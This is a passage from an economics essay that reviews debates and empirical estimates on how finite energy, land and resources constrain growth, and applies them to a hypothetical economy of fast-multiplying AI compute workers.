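Daly's argument is convincing for cakes, and economists outside his camp have conceded similar points about whole economies. Michael Toman of the research organization Resources for the Future writes in *The Roles of the Environment and Natural Resources in Economic Growth Analysis* (2003) that no economy can run on a negligible amount of energy, so at some point capital and energy have to be used together. In *The Role of Technological Change* (1980), Ayres and Miller use a growth model in which capital must contain a minimum amount of a finite resource. Knowledge can replace scarce resources in their model, but only up to a limit.

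Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Georgescu-Roegen objected that producing more capital uses up more resources, but as Couix notes, the models already include this, because capital is made from output, which takes resources to produce. Georgescu-Roegen also based his limit on the theorem about the maximum efficiency of heat engines, but an oil well isn't a heat engine, since drillers extract oil that is already in the ground rather than making it from the energy they spend.

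### What the economists replied

Solow answered in 1997 that the law of entropy has "no immediate practical importance" for modeling a brief moment in a small corner of the universe. Daly replied that the law does matter in practice, because it stops anyone from burning the same lump of coal twice. Daly was right about this. Solow made a better point than the one about entropy when he said the central issue was replacing nonrenewable resources with renewable ones. But his 1974 formula contains no renewable resource. By 2009, he thought a backstop such as solar or wind energy was a more realistic way to think about the very long run, which Couix takes as something of a concession.

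One of Stiglitz's two replies, in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz* (1997), was that economists measure output by the value of the services it provides, not by weight. His examples were a soda can that contained far less aluminum than it had a few years earlier and a calculator weighing a few ounces that had replaced pounds of machinery. The physical argument is therefore incomplete, because a minimum weight for each cake doesn't by itself limit the total value of goods and services. But a few examples of lighter products don't show whether that value could keep rising on a fixed supply of energy and materials.

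Stiglitz also replied that the models were meant only for the next 50 to 60 years. Several of Daly's allies dismissed this as an after-the-fact excuse. That was unfair, since Stiglitz had already set aside very long-run problems, including those from thermodynamics, in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), edited by Kerry Smith.

Stiglitz's reply is much less useful for an economy full of compute workers. At 3 percent annual growth, output rises about sixfold in 60 years. At 30 percent, it rises that much in less than seven years, and about seven-million-fold in 60. Physical minimums depend on the size of the economy, so with growth this fast, a horizon that was safely short for Stiglitz could include the extremes that worried Georgescu-Roegen and Daly.

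Nordhaus's optimistic example also assumes that σ stays at 1, so the same objection from physics applies. The conclusion that the question is empirical holds up better because it doesn't depend on any particular σ. Both sides therefore need evidence about how easily people can replace scarce resources and how quickly technology will improve.

Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly showed that the Cobb-Douglas formula cannot describe the production of physical goods at every scale, but they did not show how much of a resource production needs at minimum. If that minimum is a thousandth of what people use today, there is still room for a great deal of growth. Solow and Stiglitz showed that a finite stock of a resource does not by itself doom an economy, but they assumed that substitution is as easy as this result requires.

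Daly also proposed separating what firms can do with existing technology from what new technology might allow. With existing technology, output per unit of resources surely has a limit. This undermines Solow's result, which relies on capital alone. Stiglitz's result relies on technical progress, so it might survive, but only if that progress never reaches a physical limit.

Stiglitz had recognized in the 1979 chapter that the long run depends on σ when very little of the resource is left. Firms may find it easy to save energy now, while there is plenty of waste to cut, and hard later. Or they may find it hard until the price is high enough to make them switch to a completely different technology, and easy after that. Weitzman (1999), in *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion*, observes that nobody can readily measure this limiting elasticity today. For the first few decades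 of fast growth, though, σ over the next hundredfold or thousandfold expansion is more useful, and even that range extends far beyond anything firms have experienced.

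## How much substitution has been measured

Most measurements of substitution concern energy, because the oil shocks of the 1970s gave economists large price changes to study. Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and energy range from almost zero to well above 1, the value below which a fixed input caps output. The estimates differ mainly because economists use "elasticity" for several different quantities and observe firms over different lengths of time.

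### From energy bills to an elasticity

The usual method starts with what firms spend. An economist collects the prices of capital, labor and energy, along with each input's share of total cost, and fits equations of the form

$$s_i = \beta_i + \sum_j \beta_{ij} \ln p_j$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the cost share of input i, p<sub>j</sub> is the price of input j, and the regression supplies the β terms. If every β<sub>ij</sub> is zero, the shares never move, which is the Cobb-Douglas case. The equations explain costs by prices, not output by quantities, because firms choose their own quantities and a regression on them would mix up cause and effect.

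Suppose capital takes 30 percent of cost, labor 65 percent and energy 5 percent. Suppose also that the regression gives −0.03 for the term linking capital and energy and 0.02 for energy's own term. If energy then becomes 1 percent more expensive and output stays the same, firms use 0.55 percent less energy, 0.05 percent less capital and about 0.07 percent more labor. Whether capital and energy count as substitutes depends on the definition:

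| Measure | What it compares with a 1 percent rise in the energy price | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-price elasticity | Change in the use of capital | −0.05 |
| Allen elasticity | The same change, divided by energy's share of cost | −1 |
| Morishima elasticity | Change in the ratio of capital to energy | +0.50 |

The signs differ because firms can also use a third input, labor. A furniture maker facing expensive electricity might run fewer electric saws and hire more carpenters. The workshop then uses slightly less capital and much less electricity, so capital per unit of electricity rises. This could not happen if capital and electricity were the only inputs, because a firm that used less of both could not maintain its output.

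*Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity* (Stern, 2008) classifies ten such definitions and concludes that none is the single correct one. John Hicks introduced the concept in 1932 to work out how income shares change as the ratio of inputs changes. We have the same question about an economy of compute workers, so the Morishima elasticity is the closest of the three to σ.

### Estimates for capital and energy

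In the 1970s, economists disagreed about whether capital could substitute for energy. Ernst Berndt and David Wood used yearly data from 1947 to 1971 and found that the two were complements in American manufacturing. James Griffin and Paul Gregory compared several countries and found that capital and energy were substitutes. Griffin and Gregory thought yearly data missed slow adjustments. Berndt and Wood thought it more likely that the two sides were measuring different things, because many studies left out materials.

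Koetse, de Groot and Florax (2006), in *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand*, tested both explanations by pooling 156 Morishima elasticities from 21 studies of industrialized countries and checking which features of a study went with higher values. The type of data made a large difference. Leaving out materials lowered the cross-price elasticities but made no clear difference to the Morishima ones.

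A time series follows one industry or country from year to year, so it mostly captures quick responses. A cross-section compares many firms or regions at one date. Firms in places where energy has long been expensive have had time to adapt, so economists usually treat cross-sections as evidence about the long run. A panel follows many firms or regions over several years and falls in between.

| Type of data | Base case, 2006 | Adjusted for technical change, 2006 | Base case, 2008 |
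|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Panel | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Cross-section | 0.83 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

The last column comes from the journal version, Koetse, de Groot and Florax (2008), as reported in Stern's *Interfuel Substitution* (2009). The middle column adds 0.38 to each of the 2006 values, the typical gap between studies that let technical progress save more of one input than another and studies that don't. Koetse and colleagues think the adjusted values are closer to what an ideal study would find.

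That adjustment affects whether output has a limit. If the energy supply were fixed and energy started with 5 percent of income, using the 2008 values as σ would cap output at about 2.3 times, 77 times and 18 million times its starting level. With σ at 1.21, there would be no cap. The 95 percent confidence interval around 1.21 runs from 0.70 to 1.73, so the pooled evidence doesn't establish whether the long-run value is above or below 1.

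The cross-price elasticities in the 2006 version were much lower, at 0.17 in the short run, 0.05 in the medium run and 0.52 in the long run. The gap is the fall in energy use by Koetse and colleagues' own formula, although they attributed it to an income effect, in which expensive energy makes firms poorer and they buy less of everything. A cross-price elasticity near zero therefore means that firms used less energy with about the same amount of capital, not that substitution failed.

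Cross-sections may also exaggerate how much substitution is possible for the whole world. When energy gets expensive, an industry may switch to products that need less of it, which looks like substitution in the industry's totals even if no factory has changed its methods. A single country can also import energy-intensive goods instead of making them, which the world as a whole can't do.

Newer estimates still disagree about how much substitution is possible. Van der Werf (2008), in *Production functions for climate policy modeling*, used industry data from 12 OECD countries. The data fit best when capital and labor were combined first and energy was added second, the same order as in the formula with equipment and land. An earlier version, van der Werf (2007), rejected the elasticity of 1 used in several climate models and found considerably smaller values. Okagawa and Ban (2008), in *Estimation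 of substitution elasticities for CGE models*, fitted similar formulas to panel data. They found that conventional values could overstate the carbon price needed for a given cut in emissions by 44 percent, which suggests that some models assume too little substitution.

### Switching between fuels

An economy short of one fuel can also turn to another. In *Interfuel Substitution*, Stern pooled 367 observations from 46 studies of how easily industry switches between coal, oil, gas and electricity. The simple average elasticity of substitution ranged from about 0.8 for oil and electricity to 1.2 for coal and gas. The three pairs that included electricity had the lowest averages.

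Stern left out studies of power generation, so the averages don't measure how easily solar panels could replace gas in supplying a data center. They may be less discouraging for machines that run on electricity than they sound. Only 30 percent of the observations used any data from after 1990, and some individual estimates were absurd, with values as low as −22 and as high as 49.

For most pairs of fuels, substitution was easier in manufacturing than in the whole economy. Stern had earlier proposed a reason for a similar pattern between capital and energy. A factory that installs insulation uses less energy, but someone else used energy to make the insulation, so the whole economy saves less than the factory does. This matters because growth models need the value for the whole economy, but most measurements come from single industries.

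### What happened after the oil shocks

*Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) estimates how easily capital and labor together could substitute for fossil fuel in the whole American economy from 1949 to 2009. Spending on fuel as a share of output rose and fell almost in step with the price of fuel, which means people hardly changed how much they used from one year to the next. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 0.05 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another. A much higher value would fit the data only if technology had jumped forward and backward from year to year.

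Using this low elasticity, Hassler and colleagues calculated that energy-saving technology improved by 0.1 percent a year up to 1973 and by 2.54 percent a year afterward. The productivity of capital and labor grew more slowly when energy saving sped up, as one would expect if researchers had shifted from raising that productivity to saving energy. Part of the change could reflect the growth of services, which may need less energy than factories, but manufacturing alone shows a similar, somewhat weaker change.

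Economists call this directed technical change, and it can turn very poor substitution into fairly good substitution. Suppose a machine design needs equipment X and energy E in fixed proportions:

$$Y = \min(AX,\; BE)$$

Here A is output per unit of equipment and B is output per unit of energy. Designers can choose among designs, and accepting 1 percent less A lets them have b percent more B, so that A<sup>b</sup>B always equals some constant c. If they waste neither input, AX equals BE, and solving for A gives

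$$Y = c^{\frac{1}{1+b}}\, X^{\frac{b}{1+b}}\, E^{\frac{1}{1+b}}$$

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula again, with an energy share of 1/(1+b). σ is 1 once designers have had time to choose a design, even though no single design allows any substitution. Hassler and colleagues get the same result when the original design allows a little substitution.

Their own estimates put energy's long-run share at about 7 percent, with consumption growing by about 1.9 percent a year. At that share, b is about 13, so designers give up 1 percent of A to gain about 13 percent of B. If researchers could not redirect their efforts in this way, energy's share would climb toward 100 percent.

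The long-run figures are less certain than the short-run elasticity because they are more sensitive to the choice of data and method. Studies of particular technologies also suggest somewhat less flexibility than the totals for the whole economy do. In the simple version with a constant b, designers can always give up a little more A for a little more energy efficiency, which Daly said could not go on forever.

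### Old machines and new ones

A truck owner can do little to change how much fuel the truck burns per kilometer, whatever the price of diesel, but can choose a more efficient truck at the next purchase. Economists call models with this feature putty-clay, because capital is malleable like putty before it is built and rigid like fired clay afterward.

Kehoe and Atkeson (1997), in *Models of Energy Use*, compared a putty-clay model with one in which firms can reshape existing capital at a cost. Both models reproduced the small response of energy use to prices over time and the large differences in energy use between countries with different prices. But a tax that doubled the price of energy eventually lowered output by 33 percent in the model with reshapeable capital, where machines need energy even in the long run, and by only 5.3 percent in the putty-clay model. Matching the measured elasticities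 therefore isn't enough to determine how much scarce energy would lower output.

Casey (2017) combined the two explanations. In that model, firms can't change a machine's energy needs after installing it, but research makes new machines more efficient. The model matches both the short-run and long-run elasticity in American data.

Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks (2019), in *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand*, worked out how long the adjustment takes. They first showed that energy demand responds to prices at least as much in the long run as in the short run, since a firm that is free to change its technology could always keep the old one. So when higher prices lead a firm to become more efficient, the efficiency gain can't raise its energy use overall, even though cheaper operation encourages it to produce more.

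They then assumed that firms can choose a new technology only for new equipment. After t years, the fraction of the long-run response that has taken place is

$$1 - e^{-(\delta + g)t}$$

where δ is the rate at which equipment wears out and g is the growth rate of the economy. Wear removes the old machines, and growth makes those that remain a smaller part of the total. With wear of 6 percent and growth of 2 percent, typical of rich countries, half of the response takes more than eight years. The table applies the formula to faster growth as well, keeping wear at 6 percent.

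| Growth of the economy | Half of the response | 95% of the response | Size of the economy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8.7 years | 37 years | 2.1 times |
| 7% a year | 5.3 years | 23 years | 5 times |
| Doubling every two years | 1.7 years | 7.4 years | 13 times |
| Doubling every year | 0.9 years | 4 years | 16 times |

### When most of the machines are new

The table gives a good reason to expect easier substitution in a fast-growing economy. The fixed energy needs of existing machines explain most of the low short-run values. If the stock of equipment doubles every year, machines more than four years old make up at most a sixteenth of it, so their fixed energy needs would hardly matter.

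Part of the long-run response also needs no invention. Builders who expect energy to become expensive can choose an existing efficient design, as firms in countries with high energy prices do today. The oil shocks surprised most people, but investors in an economy that doubled every year could see a shortage of energy sites coming. If prices rose far enough, firms would also scrap their least productive old machines before they wore out. In the model of Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks, this scrapping causes a sharp initial drop in energy use after a large price rise.

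Adjustment takes fewer years when growth is fast, but the last column of the table is less encouraging because the economy expands much more in the meantime. At 2 percent growth, the economy has roughly doubled by the time the response is nearly complete. If it doubles every year, it is 16 times as big by then, so it needs far more energy before the new designs have fully taken over.

The time needed for invention is a bigger worry. Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks warn that adjustment would be slower than their formula implies if new technology takes years to prepare. They cite the economist Ian Sue Wing's observation that the fuel price increases of the early 1970s produced more efficient technology only in the early 1980s. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp break in 1973 that Hassler and colleagues found, though their measure covers every way of getting more output from fuel,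 including simple ones such as cutting waste. If deeper redesign does take a decade, an economy doubling every year would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

Efficiency would also have to improve far faster than it has in the past. If output doubles every year but the energy supply doubles only every 18 months, output per unit of energy has to rise by 26 percent a year, about ten times as fast as energy-saving technology improved after 1973.

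Compute workers could do much of that research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the improvement in technology at about 0.32 percent for each 1 percent of extra research effort. At that rate, doubling research effort every year would improve technology by about 25 percent a year, which is almost exactly enough. But the figure describes technology in general, and nobody knows whether it applies to energy efficiency or would hold at that speed.

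Small mismatches between equipment and energy could cause large price changes. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.05 and energy supply fell 10 percent behind the growth of equipment, energy would become about eight times as expensive relative to equipment. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) presents a global model in which resource prices are highly volatile in the short run, but the resource's share of costs is fairly stable in the long run. Price spikes would give engineers a strong reason to save energy, but they would also make it harder to decide which machines to build.

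Larger shortages would take prices well beyond the range in which anyone has measured σ. If equipment grew a hundredfold and energy only tenfold, energy would become 10 times as expensive relative to equipment at σ = 1 and 100 times as expensive at σ = 0.5. By comparison, the oil shocks multiplied fuel prices several times. Nearly all the pooled studies of capital and energy use manufacturing or farming data from 1990 or earlier. They don't measure how easily better chips could replace electricity in a data center, or how easily equipment could replace metals.

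The historical estimates all come from economies where a firm facing expensive energy could use more human labor instead, like the furniture maker who hired carpenters. Compute workers need electricity themselves, so replacing energy with labor would save much less in an economy where they do nearly all the work. This is a reason to expect a lower σ than the historical one, unless compute workers come to need very little power for each task.

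The choice between long-run and short-run estimates of substitution depends mainly on how long redesign takes compared with how long the economy takes to double. If compute workers could redesign energy-using equipment in six months, an economy that doubled every year would grow by only about 40 percent in the meantime, and the long-run estimates would apply fairly soon. If redesign still took ten years, because engineers have to build prototypes and run them long enough to find their faults, the economy would grow about a thousandfold in that time, and only designs that already existed could save energy during that growth.

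## What land and resources have cost growth so far

Economists have estimated how much limited land and resources slow economic growth, and at ordinary growth rates the effect has been small. They usually express it as a growth drag, which is the amount by which yearly growth falls short of what it would be if land and resources stayed abundant at today's cost.

In the abundant world, resources still have a price, but it doesn't rise as people use more of them. Nordhaus gives the example of irrigation water that costs $100 an acre-foot (enough to cover an acre one foot deep). In the real world, expanding farms have to pump water from deeper or farther away, so the price climbs. In the abundant world, someone has found a way to turn any amount of seawater into fresh water for the same $100. The drag is the growth people lose because they don't have such a technology.

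### A quarter of a percent a year

Nordhaus first made a rough calculation with a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labor earns 60 percent of income, capital 20 percent, natural resources 10 percent and land 10 percent:

$$Y = A\,L^{0.6}\,K^{0.2}\,R^{0.1}\,T^{0.1}$$

The workforce L grows at a rate n and technology A improves at a rate g<sub>A</sub>. Land T is fixed, and yearly resource use R shrinks at a rate μ (mu) as deposits run down. Capital K grows as fast as output, at a rate g. The growth rates then satisfy

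$$g = g_A + 0.6n + 0.2g - 0.1\mu$$

Collecting the g terms on the left and subtracting 0.8n from both sides gives the growth of output per worker:

$$g - n = \frac{g_A - 0.2n - 0.1\mu}{0.8}$$

Output per worker rises only if the rate of technological improvement, g<sub>A</sub>, is greater than 0.2n + 0.1μ, where n is the rate of population growth and μ is the rate at which resource use shrinks. Nordhaus assumed that n is 1 percent a year and μ is 0.5 percent a year, so technology has to improve by 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 percent a year. In developed countries it has improved by 1 to 2 percent a year, four to eight times as much.

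Depletion accounts for only a fifth of that 0.25 percent. The rest comes from diminishing returns, because each year 1 percent more workers share the same land and resources.

### Nordhaus's estimates for 1980 to 2050

Nordhaus then put together more careful estimates, one resource at a time. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Source of drag | Output lost by 2050 | Reduction in growth, basis points a year |
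|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 15.5 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 2.9 |
| Land | 3.6% | 5.2 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0% | 2.9 |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 4.4 |
| Total | 19.4% | 30.9 |

(The losses compound, which is why the middle column adds up to slightly more than its total.)

Half of the drag comes from energy. Nordhaus used a model of the energy industry he had built in the 1970s to compare output under actual supplies with output if today's cheap fuels were unlimited. He and several colleagues did the same for copper and found a drag of about one basis point a year. Other minerals, estimated by extending the method, added about two more.

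The last two rows, warming and pollution, cover the environment's capacity to absorb waste rather than inputs to production, and their estimates are rougher. Studies of warming put the damage at up to 2 percent of income by the middle of this century and the cost of preventing it at 1 to 5 percent, so Nordhaus settled on 2 percent. The pollution figure extends the trend in rich countries' spending on clean air and water. Nordhaus also considered a row for entropy, to answer Georgescu-Roegen, but entered zero because nearly all the useful energy that people can use up is in fuels, which the first row already counts.

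Altogether, the drag lowers total growth from 2.6 to 2.29 percent a year, and growth per person from 1.6 to 1.29 percent, with the latter falling by about a fifth. Nordhaus called the figures "extremely tentative" and noted that they leave out problems such as tropical deforestation. He was also surprised that the total drag was so close to the quarter of a percent from the formula. The match is partly luck, because the formula gives the technical progress needed to keep output per worker from falling, whereas the table compares the economy with one that has abundant resources, and it includes pollution.

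The two calculations also treat land very differently. For the table, Nordhaus used a method from Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, who multiplied land's share of income by the economy's growth rate. Denison had estimated that limited land slowed American growth by five basis points a year between 1929 and 1957, and he found similar results for postwar Western Europe. A drag of 5.2 basis points at 2.6 percent growth implies that land earns about 2 percent of income, a fifth of its share in the formula. Part of the gap may be because the estimate covers farmland but not urban land.

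### The discussants' criticisms

Martin Weitzman, who commented on the paper when Nordhaus presented it, thought the pollution figure was too low in principle. An efficient society would clean up some pollution and avoid the rest by producing less, but cleanup spending doesn't include the output given up. The true drag is twice the spending if 1 percent more spending improves the environment by 1 percent, and three times the spending if it improves the environment by only half a percent. This adjustment would raise the table's total from 31 to about 35 or 40 basis points. Weitzman considered the overall estimate reasonable but was less certain of it than Nordhaus.

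Another participant, Robert Gordon, objected that the official figures for pollution control implied a drag on growth of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which seemed too small given the amount of regulation. Nordhaus agreed that the figures left out some costs, such as research that firms never start because of environmental rules. But they also leave out savings from any inventions that the rules encourage.

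Robert Stavins found that the pessimists might be right about some renewable resources, rather than about minerals. Copper's price rises when it becomes scarce because someone owns each deposit and can charge for it, but nobody owns the fish in the open sea. Some species also can't recover once their numbers fall below a critical level. The passenger pigeon died out even though hunters didn't shoot every last bird. A resource with no price can run out without affecting any estimate that starts from market prices.

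### Resource prices and wages

Nordhaus found that most resource prices fell relative to wages, whereas they should have risen if resources had been getting scarcer relative to labor. Between 1880 and 1970, oil and coal prices fell by a factor of five to six and a half relative to hourly pay in American manufacturing. On the same measure, the prices of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by 1.6 to 2.4 percent a year over roughly a century. Even farmland prices fell, by an average of 0.8 percent a year from 1890. The exception was standing timber, whose price rose by 1.5 percent a year from 1910 to 1986.

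The decline mostly stopped around 1970, and farmland had stopped falling by 1940. Stavins mentioned research that found U-shaped price paths for many minerals. Prices fall while exploration and technology improve quickly, then rise once those gains diminish. Growth in output per hour in America fell by 1.5 percentage points after 1973, and the studies Nordhaus surveyed attribute about a quarter of a point of that to resource depletion, defined broadly to include pollution control.

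*Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth* (Stuermer and Schwerhoff, 2019) collects prices for 65 resources from 1700 to 2018. Adjusted for inflation, prices fluctuated strongly around flat or declining trends. The simplest theory of exhaustible resources predicts instead that they rise at the rate of interest.

So minerals have not become scarce in any way buyers would notice. But part of the fall in their prices relative to wages comes from rising wages. If the price of copper only keeps up with other prices while real wages grow by 2 percent a year, the hours of work needed to buy copper fall by about 2 percent a year. In an economy that can build workers, that part of the decline would disappear and might reverse.

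### Reading scarcity from today's prices

In the 1999 article, Weitzman estimated the cost of running out of minerals without predicting reserves, substitution or new technology. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel now or keep it for later. If owners expected a disastrous shortage, they would hold on to their oil, and today's price would be far above the cost of pumping it. The gap between the price and the cost of producing one more barrel is called the resource rent. A small rent means buyers and sellers don't expect oil to become extremely scarce.

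To turn this into a number, Weitzman imagined a world in which spigots deliver this year's flow of oil every year, forever, at this year's extraction cost. At first this world produces exactly as much as the real one, because it has the same machines and the same oil. But in the real world, part of income comes from selling off a stock. To make their consumption last, people would have to invest that part instead of spending it. The loss, as a fraction of consumption, is therefore

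$$\frac{\Delta W}{W} = \frac{P \times E}{C + I}$$

where P is the rent per unit, E is the amount extracted, and C + I is consumption plus net investment, or output after replacing worn-out equipment. Weitzman proved that this holds exactly in a simple growth model, whether substitution is easy or hard. If it is hard, owners expect high future prices, and the rent is already larger.

In 1994, rents on 14 minerals came to $341 billion, or 1.5 percent of a world net product of $22.2 trillion. Oil and gas accounted for 83 percent of the rents, and copper for less than 3 percent. Weitzman used the rents to estimate the loss from mineral depletion. He took future technical progress to be worth another 40 percent of net product, which lowers the loss from 1.5 to 1.1 percent. He doubted that any reasonable method could raise the figure much above 2 percent. The estimate is a loss of about 1 percent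 of consumption in an average year, so it isn't comparable with Nordhaus's 31 basis points, which is a reduction in the growth rate.

The calculation can only be as accurate as the prices it uses. It assumes competitive markets, owners who foresee the future correctly and a constant rate of interest, and it ignores pollution. Weitzman also assumed that technology improves equally in both worlds. He estimated the cost of the last unit by adding 40 percent to average costs for oil and gas and 10 percent for everything else, and he called the results "guesstimates".

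Two further assumptions limit how far the result applies to an economy of compute workers. Oil traders in 1994 presumably expected ordinary growth, and their prices reflected that. The spigots also deliver a constant flow, so the comparison measures the loss from running out but not the loss from a supply that can't grow. At 30 percent annual growth, output would be almost 14 times as large after ten years, and a constant flow of oil would be a severe limit even if it lasted forever.

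### What land and resources earn now

The World Bank publishes yearly estimates of resource rents. It subtracts the average cost of production from the price and multiplies the difference by the quantity extracted or harvested, according to Our World in Data. In 2019, the last year of the series reproduced in IndexMundi's *World*, rents were an estimated 2.02 percent of world output. Oil accounted for 1.30 percentage points, natural gas for 0.22, minerals and coal for 0.18 each, and forests for 0.14.

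These figures are lower than energy's share of income in the last section's models because they count only rent, the payment for resources that investment can't reproduce. Energy spending also covers drilling rigs, refineries and labor, which an economy can produce more of.

The rents are also unstable. They peaked at 6.13 percent of output in 1980, fell to 0.93 percent in 1998 and were back up to 4.98 percent in 2008. If Weitzman had used the fuel and mineral rents of 2008, his formula would have given a loss of roughly 4 percent, even with the allowance for technical progress. That figure is a little too high because the World Bank uses average costs. The amount of oil in the ground hardly changed between 1998 and 2008, so a single year's price is a poor guide to long-run scarcity. But even the 1980 peak was well below the 10 percent in Nordhaus's formula.

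Land is harder to measure because the rent on a house pays for both the building and the site. Rognlie (2016) found that housing's contribution to capital's share of net income rose from about 3 to 9 percent over the postwar decades, while the contribution of the rest of the private sector fell from 23 to 20 percent. Only part of the 9 percent goes to land, but the increase suggests that the land under buildings now earns much more than Denison's method allows for.

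Outside housing, land has become less important. *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sector Level* (Valentinyi and Herrendorf, 2008) divides American capital income into land, structures and equipment, and finds that land's share is by far the largest in agriculture. As people moved from farming to other work, the economy came to depend less on land. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* describes how land rents stayed almost flat during the Industrial Revolution, even though the rapid growth of population, wages and capital after 1750 should have made rents soar. The essay attributes this to coal, which replaced fuel and power that had previously come from the land.

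Resources earn about 2 percent of income and land perhaps 5 percent, the value Trammell and Korinek assume. Together, that is well under half of Nordhaus's 20 percent.

Few studies measure how much limited land and resources have slowed growth. *Natural capital and aggregate income growth* observes that growth accounting has largely ignored land, minerals, fuels and forests. The OECD's *Environmentally adjusted multifactor productivity* includes natural capital and adjusts output for pollution. But growth accounting measures how much of a country's growth came from using more resources. A country that doubles its oil production shows a positive contribution from oil, even if it would have grown faster with unlimited cheap oil.

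### Replacing population growth with compute workers

Nordhaus's formula gives a small drag partly because he assumed that the workforce grows by 1 percent a year. Suppose instead that it grows by 30 percent a year because most of the new workers are compute workers. With n at 30 and everything else unchanged, the growth of output per worker, in percent, is

$$g - n = \frac{g_A - 6 - 0.05}{0.8}$$

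The drag from diminishing returns is now 6/0.8, or 7.5 percentage points a year, up from a quarter of a point. Technology has to improve by about 6 percent a year to keep output per worker from falling. It has historically improved by 1 to 2 percent a year, which is at most a third of the rate now required, though it was several times what the old economy needed.

Total output still grows fast, by 22.4 percent a year (30 − 7.6) with no technical progress and by 23.7 percent with progress of 1 percent. With a workforce growing by 1 percent, the same formula gives output growth of 1.9 percent.

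Living standards don't have to fall when output per worker falls, because workers made of compute don't add to the human population. If that population grows by 1 percent a year, output per person rises by more than 20 percent a year.

In the formula, labor always earns 60 percent of income, so pay per worker, including that of people whom compute workers can replace, falls along with output per worker and halves about every nine years. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a related result in a model with a fixed factor such as minerals or land, where wages start to decline at a lower level of automation than they would without one. Land rents in the formula rise as fast as output, so land becomes 30 percent more expensive relative to labor every year, whereas American farmland became cheaper relative to labor over the last century.

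The calculation also assumes 30 percent growth in the compute workforce. Because the number of compute workers grows faster than output, building them takes a growing share of output unless their cost falls by about 7.5 percent a year. Hardware prices have been falling much faster than that. If they stopped falling, the workforce would grow more slowly, as it did in the economy of 100 workers once land was fixed.

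Nordhaus's shares for land and resources are probably too high, so the table repeats the calculation with lower ones. The calculation assumes constant resource use and, in the last column, no technical progress. Capital earns 20 percent of income in the first row and 30 percent in the others.

| Share of land and resources | Drag if workers grow 1% a year | Drag if workers grow 30% a year | Technical progress needed at 30% | Growth of total output at 30% |
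|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 points | 7.5 points | 6% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 0.14 points | 4.3 points | 3% | 25.7% |
| 5% | 0.07 points | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 27.9% |

Nordhaus's more careful estimates point to the middle of this range. He puts the drag at 0.31 percentage points when growth is 2.6 percent. If the drag rises in proportion to growth, it would be about 3.6 percentage points at 30 percent growth.

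### Why the small historical drag is weak evidence

The drag in every row is 30 times larger when the workforce grows 30 times faster. Scarcity has slowed growth only a little, partly because growth was already slow, so we can infer almost nothing about the drag at 30 percent growth from a drag of a third of a percentage point until we correct for speed. The record is better evidence of how much output is lost to scarcity each time the economy doubles. On Nordhaus's figures, the economy would double about 2.6 times between 1980 and 2050 and lose 19.4 percent of its output to scarcity, or roughly 8 percent per doubling.

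Resources may hold back fast growth more than they have held back growth so far. They stayed cheap because people kept finding new deposits and inventing ways to use less. Weitzman's example is fiber optics, which replaced copper in telephone networks. At 30 percent growth, explorers and engineers would have to fit a century of such improvements into about 11 years to keep resources from slowing each doubling of the economy more than before.

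Researchers might improve technology fast enough, since many of them would be compute workers. Given Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of how research responds to effort, if research effort grew 30 percent a year, technology would eventually improve by 9.6 percent a year, more than the 6 percent needed in the worst row of the table. Growth has also sped up before despite scarce farmland, but that took centuries and relied on coal, which no one had yet used on a large scale.

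The historical shares are the other weak point. They come from economies in which labor and resources grew at fairly similar rates, and the formula assumes that they stay the same even when labor grows 30 percent a year and resources hardly grow. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the share of land and resources rises. If it reached 50 percent and labor still earned three times as much as capital, the drag would be 17 percentage points a year. Without technical progress, output would then grow by about 13 percent a year, and more slowly as the share rose further.

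## The power and land that a compute worker needs

How soon fixed inputs slow growth depends partly on how much of them each new compute worker uses. A compute worker doing office work needs roughly 90 watts, about as much as a human body, and a solar farm can supply that from about eight square meters of land. The power estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and the land estimate would be off by the same factor.

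### From a server to a worker

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion* starts from a current server with eight AI chips, which draws about 12 kilowatts and performs about 30 PFLOP/s, or 30 million billion arithmetic operations per second. Binder assumes one PFLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, so the server could run 30 compute workers at once, at 400 watts each.

People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, though, and a server can run through all of them. Replacing one person therefore takes 2,000/8,760, or about 0.23, of a PFLOP/s around the clock:

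$$0.23 \text{ PFLOP/s} \times \frac{12{,}000 \text{ watts}}{30 \text{ PFLOP/s}} \approx 91 \text{ watts}$$

One server does the work of about 130 people. Physical jobs need a robot as well. Binder assumes that a robot draws about 1 kilowatt and, by working almost nonstop, replaces about four people. That adds 250 watts per replaced worker, for a total of about 340 watts.

A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day uses about 120 watts, about 20 of them in the brain. *More than MACs* (2025) divides the brain's power by the speed of speech and gets about 6 joules per spoken word, which is more than language models use per word on current chips. The comparison is loose because the brain also handles sight, hearing and control of the body during speech, and because producing a word isn't the same as doing a job.

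People use far more energy outside their bodies than inside them. American power plants generate 12,712 kilowatt-hours per person per year (Hunner 2026). That is an average of 1,450 watts, or 16 times what the office compute worker needs. Counting fuel for cars, heating and industry, the average American uses around 9,000 watts.

### How much computing a brain's work takes

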